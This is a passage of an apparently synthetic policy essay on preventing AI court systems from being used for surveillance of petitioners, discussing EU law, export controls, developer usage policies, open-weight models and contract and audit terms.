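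None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for court systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also excludes AI that a state uses exclusively for national security. A government that regarded protest as a security matter could try to avoid the law by calling its petition forecast a security system. A court platform that also drafted wage judgments would still fall under the Act, because its use would not be exclusively for security. But a security agency could run the forecast on its own copy of the court data outside the Act, so a ban on copying the data matters as much as a rule about what the court's own software may do.

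### Export controls and the listing of iFlyTek

Since 2021, EU export law has moved some way towards the broader meaning of dual-use. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exporters need permission to sell cyber-surveillance items abroad if the buyer is likely to use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls this a catch-all control because it also covers items not on the official list. Older catch-all controls dealt with weapons of mass destruction and armies under embargo.

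Whether a product counts as a cyber-surveillance item depends on its design. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that the item must be "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of individuals" through data from information and telecommunication systems. A tool that scans private messages for calls to protest would probably qualify, but a transcription program or drafting assistant would not, whatever a court later did with it. A rule about original design will therefore nearly always fail to cover products repurposed after sale. The law firm adds that companies had to judge for themselves whether their products met the definition, because legislators dropped the European Commission's plan to specify the items.

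American export controls can restrict sales to named customers. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlyTek on its Entity List, together with seven other Chinese technology companies and a number of Xinjiang police bodies, citing human rights abuses in the region. Companies then needed a licence to supply the listed organisations with American goods, software or technology. The listing restricts what iFlyTek can buy but not what it can sell, and some courts were using its language model five years later. The listing may have raised iFlyTek's costs or delayed its products, but there is no way to observe how the company would have done without it. American companies could learn from the listing, years before most research on Chinese court AI, that one of the main suppliers also served the police.

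The United States has also restricted the advanced chips used to train the largest models. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises the assumption behind such rules that a system's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it. It discusses an American framework of January 2025 that used computing power to decide what to regulate. Four months later, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the framework. Court data are a strong example in the paper's favour, because a small model is enough to read wage claims for signs of anger. The Llama model in the code that OpenAI found has eight billion parameters and can run on a good laptop.

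*The LLM Mirage* proposes instead to define the weaponisation of AI by intent, demonstrated capability and the international law of armed conflict. This definition would work for a targeting system but would do little about a list of petitioners, because there is no armed conflict and proving intent raises the problem of purpose again.

### Usage policies and downloadable models

Developers also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's policies, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, forbid the use of its AI for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals". This rule describes the harm better than export law does, and OpenAI can enforce it without a government's help. It banned the accounts in all three reports.

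OpenAI banned the users after ChatGPT had polished the sales pitches and debugged the code. Losing access may have slowed a small contractor with weak English, but it could not disable the monitoring tool, whose analysis was to run on Llama. Meta's licence for Llama includes a use policy, but Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that sets no limits on use. The user in the Takaichi case claimed that teams in one province had experimented with R1 and Alibaba's Qwen on their own computers, which OpenAI could not confirm.

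A Chinese developer's rules would probably not fill the gap. Ryan and colleagues describe regulations that require AI service providers to detect and remove content that "subverts state power" or "disrupts social order", with tests covering 31 categories of risk. Regulations with these aims give a company no reason to stop serving a petition office.

So far OpenAI's policy has done more to inform the public than to prevent surveillance. Without the company's reports, outsiders would not know that someone apparently working for the Chinese state wanted to match travel bookings with police records. OpenAI learned this by examining what its users typed, and a court that used such a service would expose litigants' files to the same kind of inspection by a private company. If the court ran a model on its own computers, the files would stay private, but the developer could not detect abuse.

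### What controls could cost

Controls strict enough to prevent misuse will sometimes obstruct legitimate work. Judges hear cases about riots, stalking, smuggling and spying, so court files contain many words that a safety filter might reject. If a model refused to summarise a protester's trial, it would slow the case down, perhaps while the protester was in custody. Hussain accepts that surveillance has good uses, such as identifying fallen soldiers and documenting war crimes.

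This objection is strongest against filters in the model and blanket limits on exports, which restrict judges and police officers alike, and much weaker against controls on access. A limit of fifty files a day would hardly inconvenience even a Shenzhen judge with three new cases each working day, but would stop someone from collecting 5,000 names in an afternoon.

Domestic substitutes are a more serious objection to foreign controls. Shanghai's prosecutors use DeepSeek, and Chinese companies built every court system described here. If American and European companies refused to sell to Chinese courts, the courts would lose little. A company can still have good reason to refuse, since taking part in repression is wrong even when someone else would have done it, but its refusal is unlikely to protect Wang.

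Foreign controls have more effect where a court depends on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies also sell abroad, and Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, an Open Forum piece by three of them, proposes that democracies restrict exports of surveillance technology, require human rights checks on suppliers, and adopt procurement rules that exclude opaque or politically filtered models. The procurement rules look the most promising for courts, because a government has little influence over a foreign police force but can decide which contracts its own courts sign.

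### Terms for a court's contract

Chinese law already requires a contract of this general kind. Under Article 21 of the Personal Information Protection Law, an organisation that hands data to a contractor must agree with the contractor on the purpose, time limit, types of data and protective measures. The contractor must return or delete the data when the contract ends and may not subcontract without permission. Courts in any country could build on this with terms like the following.

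| Term | What the contract would require | Misuse it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of purposes | Filing, service, hearings, drafting and enforcement only | A new use that nobody has announced |
| Closed list of fields | The software extracts only the fields in an annex | A hidden field for threats to petition |
| Access by case | Staff open their own cases; any other needs a written reason | A favour for a friend in the township |
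| Access logs | A record of user, time, file, question and destination, which neither court nor supplier can alter | Denial afterwards |
| No bulk export | No copying of files in bulk and no permanent link to police or petition offices | Lists of names |
| Expiry of flags | Warnings end with the case | A label that follows Wang to his next lawsuit |
| Independent audit | A yearly check by a body that neither side chooses, with published results | Quiet agreement between court and supplier |

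If the court wants to help people like Wang, the closed list of purposes should include sharing data with the unpaid-wages fund. Giving the fund his name, his bank details and the amount he is owed would then be a publicly stated use, and the contract could exclude anything the fund does not need, such as his workmates' statements.

Logs need to include the text of every question users ask a language model. A single question, such as which of this month's claimants sound angry, may be a new use of the data, and it would leave no other trace.

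An auditor who only reads log entries at random may miss many improper lookups. If staff look up a million files in a year and 500 of the lookups are improper, a random sample of 2,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no improper ones. Searching the log for lookups outside a user's own cases would find many more. The auditor could also add invented litigants to the database, each with a telephone number that rings in the auditor's office. If 20 of 100,000 files were invented, a list of 5,150 names chosen at random would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one. The chance would be higher if the invented litigants resembled Wang, with an unpaid judgment in their favour. If a township official then called one of them to ask about travel plans, the auditor would have proof that names were leaving the court.

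Some developers have tried to enforce limits on a model's use through the way they deliver it. According to Hussain, OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War bans certain uses, including mass domestic surveillance, and provides the model only through the cloud, so the department never holds a copy. A court could instead run the model on its own machines to protect litigants and rely on the auditor to look for abuse.

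A contract binds only the court and its supplier, and they can agree to change it. If a political-legal committee ordered a Chinese court to add a petition score, the court and supplier would be unlikely to sue each other, and China has no obvious independent body to appoint as auditor. The terms would be most useful where a judge, a legislature or a data protection authority could punish a breach. Where none of them can, a closed list of fields still has some value if the court has to publish amendments, because the supplier could add the score only through a new annex that named the field.
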